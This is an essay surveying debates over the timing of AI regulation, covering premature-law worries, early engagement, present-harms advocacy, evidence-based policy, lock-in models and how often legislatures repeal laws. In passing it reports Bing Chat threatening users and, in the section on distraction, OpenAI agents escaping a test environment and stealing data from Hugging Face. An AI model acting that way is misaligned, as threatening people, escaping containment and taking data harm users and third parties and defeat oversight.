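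The most direct reply comes from Karnofsky, who had warned of premature regulation in 2016. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he still thought that early rules could be ill-conceived, but also that a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. For example, to find out how much AI would help somebody make a biological weapon, researchers may need an AI that can actually help, and by then the risk may be significant. He proposed releasing a rough version of safety practices and improving it, as technology companies do with products.

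Karnofsky conceded that governments can't revise laws as companies revise products, and that agencies are hard to abolish. He therefore suggested laws that leave the details to people who can change them. A law could require companies to publish their safety practices and submit to outside audits, without prescribing the practices. It could set up an expert institute with limited powers, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms. The first option requires a good deal of trust in companies, and Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Leicht and Ball would accept much of his proposal, and disagree with him mostly about how urgently governments should go beyond it.

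### How much ignorance is left in 2026

Researchers know more about advanced AI than they did in 2016. The most capable systems of 2026 are large machine-learning models that can work as agents on long tasks, which for now answers MIRI's question about what advanced AI would look like. Researchers can also study cyberattacks by real agents, which earlier writers had to imagine, so the dangerous systems are no longer all hypothetical.

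People can know that a risk exists without knowing how likely or severe it is, and Clark found forecasters weakest at judging those two things. It is still hard to measure how much a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, and tests on today's models may miss the risks of the next ones. There is also no agreed way to make a very capable AI reliably accept shutdown. A law that prescribed one technical remedy could therefore still be premature in 2026, but lawmakers can require incident reports without knowing the remedy.

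One supporter of SB 1047 made a similar point online in 2025, when asked how Anthropic could be trying to automate AI research if it was still too soon to regulate. The supporter answered that it made little sense to ask when to regulate without asking what the rule would be. Given the state of the science, this person favoured general frameworks and liability and opposed laws that prescribe specific tests, but would change position if the tests became good enough.

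### Telling officials that AI is powerful

Some people in AI safety thought it risky even to explain the dangers of advanced AI to governments. If a researcher told a minister that advanced AI could overpower humanity, the minister might conclude that it could overpower the country's enemies, and fund a crash programme to build it first. Or the minister might remember only that AI is frightening, and restrict a harmless use that had been in the news.

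Dewey had feared that governments would race once they noticed how much power was at stake. MIRI's submission explains that a race would be bad for safety because developers who are afraid of losing have more reason to cut corners. The Stanford panel worried about the opposite reaction, that scare-mongering would turn people against technology that would benefit them. Clark suspects that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 backfired, although with other developers and not officials, by leading more people to build and release similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

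This argument calls for a more demanding kind of delay than the others. Researchers who wait for better definitions or better science can still advise governments in the meantime. Under this argument they should keep quiet, or at least confine themselves to research and cooperation between developers. But officials will hear that AI is powerful anyway, from the companies selling it and from their own armed forces. If safety researchers say nothing, officials are more likely to hear about the power without the danger. Freitas-Groff also doubted that outreach has to polarise people, and blamed confrontational campaigns for the polarisation.

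MIRI itself did warn the White House of the danger in a 2016 submission. The submission also asked for research, which gave officials something to do besides race. In November 2023 MIRI's chief executive sent a written statement to a US Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement*). President Trump later cited national competitiveness when he tried to preempt state AI laws. This fits the fear that officials would think mainly of winning, but it doesn't show that safety warnings led him to think that way.

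## The case for engaging early

Flynn's advice to wait drew a long reply in September 2017 from a forum user called klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of policymaking in Washington. Nobody can check that claim from a username, but the argument doesn't need it. Klevanoff agreed with Flynn that early choices in AI policy can be hard to undo, and thought this was a reason to distrust the consensus for holding back. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

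1. Many problems in AI strategy are "wicked", meaning that people can't agree on what the problem is or tell when they have solved it. Confidence in most recommendations will therefore stay low, and more research may cost more than it is worth.
2. Governments will make AI policy whether or not AI strategists advise them.
3. Most of the other people competing to shape that policy care less about rigour and human welfare.
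4. Their policies will be hard to undo too, and so will their influence, because officials go on listening to the people who advised them early.
5. Silence can therefore do more damage than a flawed recommendation.

"Inaction on the part of AI strategists will not mean an absence of policy", klevanoff wrote, only policy that somebody had thought about less.

Flynn compared a mistaken law with no law, while klevanoff compared it with the law that somebody else would write. This difference changes the value of Muehlhauser's grant, which was worth 10 units on average. Suppose other people pass a law that does 20 units of harm if the grant does nothing, which happens 60% of the time, or if nobody makes the grant. Making the grant then gives 0.25 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.60 × 20 = −2 units, against −20 for staying out, so the grant is worth 18. If the other people's law would instead do 20 units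 of good, the totals are 22 and 20, and the grant is worth only 2.

So the case depends a lot on whether other people would write worse laws, and klevanoff gave little evidence that they would. The evidence that governments were about to act was better, though it was mostly about national strength: China's new AI plan, a programme on AI at a Washington security think tank, and remarks by Vladimir Putin on AI's strategic importance. None of these was a regulation, but they suggested that officials would soon have a framing for AI, possibly a military one.

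Klevanoff wanted to reach officials first, since people tend to anchor on the first account of a subject they hear. It seemed better for officials to first hear about AI as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage. Publishing proposals early would also let critics improve them in the years before any became law. Strategists could learn from early mistakes, provided the mistakes were reversible.

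Klevanoff's argument requires early moves to last, since otherwise there would be no advantage in making them, but it also requires early mistakes to be fixable. Both can hold if framings and reputations last while individual rules don't. Klevanoff admitted, though, that people may not know in advance which actions they can reverse, and suggested research on path dependence in policymaking.

### Inaction also locks things in

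The Collingridge dilemma implies that a government that waits to regulate AI will have to undo or work around whatever designs companies and their customers have settled on by then, so waiting also limits its options.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes among its eight principles that early choices about technical design and governance can create lasting path dependencies. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and it backs no particular bill. Its example of path dependency is the founding of the internet. Engineers designed the early protocols for a fairly small community of users who mostly trusted one another, and others have been adding security ever since.

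The internet shows that early choices last, but not that a legislature in the 1970s would have made better ones. A bad early rule could have lasted just as long. Bommasani and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that assessing risks early makes it easier to include safety in the first designs.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

One reader who replied to klevanoff suggested that people worried about general AI start with policy on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, because politicians were already worried about the jobs it might replace. People who did this could build reputations to use later. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) made a fuller case for cooperation between people concerned with near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned with long-term ones. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's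 High-Level Expert Group on AI.

Stix and Maas borrow a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, which people make when they agree on what to do but set aside their disagreement about why. They give two conditions for using one: the disagreement must be unlikely to end soon or too time-consuming to argue through, and both sides must share an urgent practical problem. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI, someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears loss of human control might both support letting outsiders test a model before its release, without agreeing on which danger is greater.

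Stix and Maas thought the time for this was limited. AI policy was a young field, so people could still change how problems were framed and which instruments were used, but that would get harder as public perceptions and commercial interests settled. They already saw public discussion drifting towards competition and arms races. If the two groups quarrelled in public, officials might start to treat them as rival lobbies rather than as experts.

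They support this with three cases:

- **Nanotechnology.** A public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley fixed a caricature of the field in people's minds, and researchers missed a chance to engage politicians together.
- **Genetic engineering.** The openness of the scientists and lawyers at the 1975 Asilomar conference encouraged an informed public debate.
- **Missile defence.** Plans for international control of nuclear weapons failed in the 1940s. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists united against anti-ballistic missile systems, kept up links with Soviet scientists and persuaded American officials, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

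Three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the successes. The American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to limit an expensive arms race. The two successful groups also had specific requests, laboratory precautions in one case and limits on a particular weapon in the other, while the nanotechnologists apparently didn't. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, which also weakens the idea that early gains last.

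Stix and Maas respond to the view that it is too early to act, but not quite to Flynn's version of it. They doubt that many people firmly believe today's research will be useless for future AI systems, and they expect it to stay useful for longer than sceptics assume. Flynn, however, wanted research to go ahead and only concrete proposals to wait. Stix and Maas's observation that shocks drive policy is a better reply to him, because legislators responding to a scandal are unlikely to wait for strategists to finish their work. They cite public anger over a biased algorithm for British visa applications, and laws such as the Illinois act on video interviews, as signs that AI scandals push governments to act.

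### When a demand for evidence favours doing nothing

By the mid-2020s, opponents of AI laws were more likely to ask for evidence than to call regulation premature. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but think that setting the standard too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

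Proponents of engaging early argue in part that companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the incident. Some effects of AI are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a record of safe operation can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes had made safety warnings easier to neglect.

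Some advocates of early engagement also compare the demand for evidence with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy argued similarly in 1990. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and the tobacco industry used doubt to dismiss existing evidence. Karnofsky and MIRI, who worried about catastrophe but opposed regulation in 2016, had no comparable evidence to dismiss. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and whether any amount would satisfy them, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks is stalling.

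*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes between substantive and process regulation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule quickly, because the rule produces that information.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures for AI. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to register them, assess their risks, allow independent assessments, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a legal requirement, companies may never write these documents, because lawyers advise them against recording dangers in emails and memos that an opponent could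 use in court.

Clark's fear that policy is a ratchet also applies here, since a reporting rule could lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. This seems to overlook that a reporting law also creates officials whose jobs depend on it, and they may ask for more powers whatever the reports contain. But a mistaken reporting rule would still do much less harm than a mistaken ban, since the harm would mostly be unnecessary paperwork.

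The two camps have moved closer on this. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and sixteen others called for a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticised the article for setting vague goals and for not listing the industry ties of five of its authors. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which counts simulations and historical cases as evidence and recommends policies that generate more evidence. It supports public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

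### An advocate's answer to the funders

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe bluntly criticized the cautious funders in his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic AI risk. He estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. Muehlhauser had described his 2023 proposals as tentative, and Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 most AI governance policies no longer warranted such caution.

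In his view, radical uncertainty is justified only at the very beginning of a field. Gregor Mendel should not have proposed biodiversity laws while biologists were still arguing about what made species different, but today there is no need to doubt that protecting wetlands helps. He thought researchers now knew enough about how AI systems go wrong to at least require a company to get a second opinion before releasing a model that costs a billion dollars. The opinion could come from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher with legal protection against retaliation.

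Green-Lowe estimated that his organisation's stricter proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which he valued at $1 trillion, assuming $1 million per life.

The calculation assumes that the law could only help. Muehlhauser worried that a law might also raise the risk, and a law as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one would have no net benefit. Green-Lowe argues more convincingly that anyone who still has doubts should name a specific harm. Muehlhauser had done so in 2020, when he suggested that strict rules might give an advantage to less careful countries. Green-Lowe replied that moderate rules wouldn't lose the United States its lead and that companies' threats to move abroad weren't credible. This reply works fairly well for an audit requirement, which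 costs little compared with training the model, but less well for a strict licensing system.

He also thought there was no time to wait. Even a bill with massive support, introduced in May 2025, might not produce working rules until October 2027. If advocates first spent three years building a movement, the rules would arrive in about 2030, when AI companies might be too powerful for the government to control. Advocates also couldn't prepare quietly and then mobilise, as Flynn had hoped, because people learn political skills by using them. Waiting wouldn't soften the opposition either. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and although most worked on other subjects, someone would notice an AI safety bill whenever it appeared.

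Support for regulation changes over time, though Green-Lowe may be right that opposition is roughly constant. The release of ChatGPT opened opportunities that hadn't existed a few months before, so timing can make a difference. He also had a financial interest in the question. His series opened with an appeal for donations to keep the Center running, and the Center has since closed for lack of money.

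### Turning up without knowing what to ask for

Even if klevanoff was right that governments would legislate anyway, a strategist who gets a meeting with a senator still has to recommend something. In 2021, AI strategists had not agreed on what to recommend, unlike the experts on Soviet nuclear weapons whom Muehlhauser cited as a model. An adviser with nothing definite to propose may lend credibility to somebody else's bill, or use up goodwill on a proposal that the field later regrets.

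The Center for AI Policy's record gives this objection some support. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and a former employee wrote that they didn't really know whether the work had made a difference. The Center's clearest successes came when it had wording to offer. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office more power.

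Supporters of engaging early can reply that someone who doesn't know the right rule can still ask for the means to find it:

- **Disclosure** brings out what companies know, through the registration, risk assessments and incident reports that Casper and colleagues describe.
- **Capacity** means officials who can understand the reports, for instance in a government institute with its own technical staff.
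- **Review clauses** require a legislature or regulator to look at a rule again. Bommasani and colleagues want something similar for the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, so that governments can change the numbers or replace the measure altogether.

These requests suit an adviser who is unsure whether misuse, accidents or discrimination will matter most. They also address much of Flynn's concern about path dependence, since they are meant to make later corrections easier. But someone has to decide which companies must report and what counts as an incident, and those decisions can build in a framing too. An institute may also stay focused on the risks it was founded to study.

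Disclosure wouldn't settle the disagreements that troubled Muehlhauser most, either. Incident reports can show that a model deceives its users, but not whether slower progress in the United States would make the world safer. An early adviser would have had to guess at that in 2017, and might still have to now.

Advocates could have made some of the requests from the start. In 2016, the Stanford panel opposed a general AI law but asked for technical experts at every level of government. A strategist in 2017 could have lobbied for such experts without claiming to know what the law should eventually require. Disclosure rules for frontier models would have been harder to write then, because the large general-purpose models they now cover did not yet exist.

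## The case for regulating present harms first

Flynn and klevanoff disagreed about when to act, but both were thinking mainly about advanced AI that nobody had built yet. Researchers on algorithmic discrimination, trade unions, civil-rights groups and some state legislators focused instead on software that employers, lenders and police forces were already using. They didn't accept that laws on such software were premature or aimed at the wrong target.

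In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose title refers to language models that string words together without understanding them. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on the paper objected to the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

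The authors published a fuller reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, massive data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility away from companies, writing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, make synthetic media recognisable and answer for what their systems produce. Some of these requirements would apply to models rather than their uses, so concern about present harms doesn't always lead to use-based rules.

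Later that year more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the American and British trade union federations, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, before his AI summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their examples of people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. The organisations argued that dealing with such problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

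Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, even used the pacing problem as a reason to hurry. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI was changing faster than legislators could write policy, "which is why we need to act now", and called the bill "just a first step".

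### A standard that already existed

People who wanted laws on biased software already had a test for bias in American civil-rights law, which recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means applying the same requirement to everyone when it screens out one group much more than another and the employer can't show that the job needs it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them were doing well.

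Disparate impact law is well suited to software because nobody has to prove intent. A program trained on a company's past hiring may favour men even without data on applicants' sex, by picking up on hobbies or career breaks. A court can look at the results and ask whether the requirements of the job justify them.

In 1978 federal agencies published a rule of thumb for judging the results, known as the four-fifths rule. An investigator works out each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, and compares it with the highest group's rate. If the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher one, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose a program screens 400 applicants for a job:

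| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Invited to interview | 60 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |

The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the employer has to explain the difference. If the program had invited 48 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The four-fifths rule works badly for very small and very large numbers of applicants. If an employer interviews four men out of ten and three women out of ten, the ratio is 0.75, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal. If a program picks 3,000 men out of 10,000 and 2,500 women out of 10,000, the ratio is 0.83, although chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 500 people. The 1978 guidelines allow for both problems, so a ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out a finding of adverse impact. The problem with large numbers matters more for AI, since one program can screen applicants for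 many employers.

Legislators borrowed from this law. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish ratios of this kind for their hiring tools but does not set a minimum ratio. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing civil-rights law, so the definition can change as that law changes.

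But if existing law already forbids the harm, it isn't obvious that a new law is needed. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The government brought the case without an AI statute, but it was lucky to have a claim, which began when a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Most people whose job applications are rejected by software never find out. This is a good argument for requiring employers to tell applicants about the software and to publish results, but a weaker one for new duties on how companies manage risk.

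The disparate-impact standard has also become less settled. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws and have more reason to act now that federal enforcement is a lower priority.

### Practice for later rules

Advocates also hoped that enforcing such laws would build institutions. Colorado's law, as the Senate passed it, required developers to report any algorithmic discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within 90 days. An office that receives such reports has to learn how to question companies about their software, which records to demand, and how to determine whether the developer or the customer is to blame. These skills would be useful to anyone enforcing a law on frontier models.

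Other skills wouldn't transfer. Discrimination law works because a hiring program makes thousands of decisions, and an investigator can measure a rate from them. Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a regulator would have to judge tests, security plans and warning signs instead, which civil-rights lawyers aren't particularly trained to do. Experience with hiring software would therefore help a future frontier regulator more with legal work than with technical work.

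### Does talk of catastrophe distract lawmakers?

Many people who work on present harms also counter that speculation about catastrophe diverts attention from those harms and suits large companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*The AGI Mythology*, part of a 2025 report by the think tank AI Now, gives the most detailed version of this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. AI Now argues that companies attract investment by promising AGI, and that people who warn about AGI help those companies by making flawed products look all-powerful. In AI Now's view, the warnings also feed the idea of an arms race with China, reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, and give governments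 an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already use.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Another explanation for the timing is that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer and stolen data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Common Dreams, *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*).

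*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Investment in AI may have risen along with such talk, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew effort away from present harms. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could have that effect, but they can do so whether or not existential risk is real.

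The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

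The existential headlines worked as intended. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The headlines changed those ratings as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
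|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the table supports the distraction charge, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for false positives, and after the correction the fall just missed the usual threshold for significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment. However, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the experiments differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and every participant rated a single statement about immediate harms, whereas those in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no "consistent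 evidence" of distraction fits the results better than their title does.

The experiments also measured something narrower than AI Now's concern. A person can rate every risk highly at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads it more carefully, as evidence that individuals are not distracted, and leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

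The evidence on whether fears of catastrophe have distracted institutions from present harms is patchy. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic risks, which supports the critics. But President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. In August 2023, a few months after the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was more than twice the foundation's 2021 grant to the group. One foundation's choices can't settle the matter, but this one doesn't seem to have been distracted.

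State legislators don't seem to have been distracted either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) sorts 210 state bills that would have put duties on industry. About 42% dealt with particular uses of AI and 29% with particular technologies. These categories don't separate present harms from catastrophe, so the count is only a rough guide. Bills are also easier to introduce than to pass, and CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) reports that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination introduced that year failed. Woodruff's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that Rodriguez blamed company money and the Trump administration when his own law ran into trouble.

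Attention may have shifted toward frontier labs since then. In 2026 Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that reining in those labs must be the "top priority in Congress", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If Congress agreed, regulating hiring software would have to wait. Whether putting frontier labs first would be a distraction depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and measuring attention won't resolve disagreement about that.

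### Where this view conflicts with the fear of lock-in

Advocates of laws on present harms have a good answer to the charge that lawmakers knew too little to regulate. In Colorado's case, the discrimination was documented and the legal test for it was decades old. But Colorado also asked companies to run risk-management programmes, and nobody knew how much discrimination those would prevent. Its law therefore seems well timed in addressing the harm but premature in its choice of remedy.

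The two sides disagree more deeply about framing. Colorado's law covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers isn't high-risk under that definition. Someone worried about lock-in would expect officials to keep looking for AI's dangers in the areas the law first covered. In Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, Rodriguez also says he hoped Colorado would set an example for the rest of the country, and states that copied the law would copy its mistakes along with its benefits. Advocates can reply that a discrimination law doesn't have to deal with hacking, any more than a fire code does.

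That reply works if a legislature treats the discrimination law as one of several, but not if "present harms first" means leaving catastrophic risks until later. Rodriguez and the groups that wrote to Sunak described their demands as a start. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, went further and said that concern should not focus on "imaginary" digital minds. A legislature that followed their advice in 2023 might still have passed disclosure rules that helped with both kinds of risk, but it would have had no reason to ask companies about cyberattacks by autonomous agents.

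A legislature can regulate both present harms and catastrophic risks. The EU did so in one act. In autumn 2025 California enacted SB 53, on frontier models, and within weeks a law on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. Campaigners also have some reason to combine the two. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and messages about existential risk had the least. The test didn't measure whether one message weakens another, but the results suggest that people who fear catastrophe could win more support by starting with present harms.

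Some activists now treat present harms and future risks as one cause. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), by longtime campaigners for social justice, calls for a moratorium on new computing capacity for the largest models until there are enforceable standards on safety, the environment and transparency.

Preemption could still set the two groups against each other. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against a federal law that requires basic disclosure and then stops states from adding stricter rules. This is also a fear of lock-in, in this case of a weak rule. People who care mainly about catastrophe might accept such a law if the disclosure covered frontier models, but those who care mainly about hiring and housing would lose the state laws and gain very little.

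## How hard is it to change a law once it has passed?

Flynn and Clark expected a bad AI law to last, while klevanoff hoped people could learn from early mistakes and fix them. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on who is right.

Suppose that there are two periods of equal length. The right rule does 1 unit of good in each period it is in force, and a wrong rule does *w* units of harm. A legislature that acts now has a probability *p* of passing the right rule. If it passes a wrong one, that rule persists into the second period with probability *L* (for lock-in), and otherwise the legislature replaces it with the right one. A legislature that waits has no rule in the first period and a probability *q* of passing the right rule in the second. Waiting is therefore worth *q*, and acting now is worth

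*p* − (1 − *p*)*w* + *p* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *L*) − *Lw*]

The first two terms cover the first period and the rest cover the second. Now let *p* be 0.4 and *w* be 0.5, so that an early rule is more likely to be wrong than right but a wrong rule does only half as much harm as the right one does good. The first period is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 1.5*L*) = 1 − 0.9*L*. Acting now is worth 1.1 − 0.9*L* in total, and waiting is better whenever that is less than *q*:

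| Chance of passing the right rule later (*q*) | Waiting is better if *L* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 |

Someone who thinks a good law will almost certainly still be available later should wait even if only a quarter of bad rules persist, while someone who thinks the chance to pass one will mostly be gone should act even if four-fifths of them do. These two people disagree about *L* and *q*, but they can agree completely about how ignorant lawmakers are today, since *p* is the same in every row.

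The result also depends on how harmful a wrong rule is. If it does 2 units of harm instead of 0.5, acting now is worth 0.2 − 1.8*L*, so waiting is better in all three rows even if the legislature corrects every mistake. Karnofsky's worry in 2016 was similar and did not depend on lock-in. If the second period counts for ten times as much as the first, the thresholds in the table fall to about 0.12, 0.46 and 0.79, because a bad rule that persists has longer to do harm.

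The model leaves out the possibility that a legislature waits and then passes a wrong rule anyway. This was klevanoff's main concern, and it would make waiting less valuable. The model also leaves out learning from enforcement, so it undervalues the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues proposed. Finally, it treats *L* and *q* as unrelated, when a legislature too divided to repair a bad law will probably be too divided to pass a good one later. If so, the division that makes early mistakes dangerous also makes waiting less attractive.

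### What happens to a government's power while it waits

Steven Callander of Stanford's business school argues that *q* falls over time. In *Regulating AI* (2025), a short chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, he imagines a policymaker who wants what is best for society but doesn't yet know which rules would achieve it. She can learn very little in a laboratory because AI's effects on society appear only when people use it. She learns faster when the industry grows faster.

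Growth also brings political power. A large industry has employees and suppliers who vote, money for campaigns and perhaps a sympathetic public. By the time the policymaker knows the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to stop her from passing it. Callander examines whether a government can still do anything about harms after they happen, whereas earlier economic models mostly dealt with whether it could learn about them beforehand. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

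Callander makes this argument without equations or estimates, so he can't say how quickly *q* falls. He would have the legislature hand authority over AI to an independent agency early on, before the industry can prevent it. He doesn't conclude that governments should write detailed rules immediately, because he accepts that nobody knows what the right ones are. He suggests that finance would look different if the United States had created its consumer finance regulator before the industry's malpractice in the 2000s. He also suggests keeping the ingredients of political power in separate firms, for example by splitting the parts of the industry with the most money from the parts with the most jobs.

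His argument is a problem for people who want to act early and correct later. An industry that can block a good law in ten years can also gut one that passed this year, so an early law protects the public only if it is hard to change. Callander likes agencies partly because some American legislation needs a supermajority, which makes an agency difficult to overrule. Clark largely agreed that an agency would last, but opposed new ones because governments rarely give power back.

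### How often legislatures change what they have passed

Statutes often change after they pass, at least in the United States. Congress now makes more than 8,000 amendments to federal statutes each year and has made nearly half a million since the country's founding, according to *The Amended Statute* (Cross 2025). Many of these could be trivial, though, and the count doesn't show how many faults Congress left uncorrected.

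Congress does not often repeal major laws. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012 in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, or about two every three years. In a separate study of landmark laws passed from 1951 to 2006, Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision (Good Authority). He found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily (LegBranch, *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, 2010).

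Ragusa gives three reasons why repeal is hard in *Undoing Past Policies*, an essay on the Congress elected in 2024:

- **Little room to bargain.** Members who write a new law can trade favours until they have a majority, but a repeal offers a choice between the law and whatever came before it.
- **New supporters.** People and companies that benefit from a law will fight to keep it.
- **Party loyalty.** The party that passed the law will usually defend it, even if it is defective, to deny its rivals a victory.

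He and Birkhead also classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. But Congress sometimes repeals a law quickly. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* describes how Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, an expansion of health insurance for the elderly, the year after passing it.

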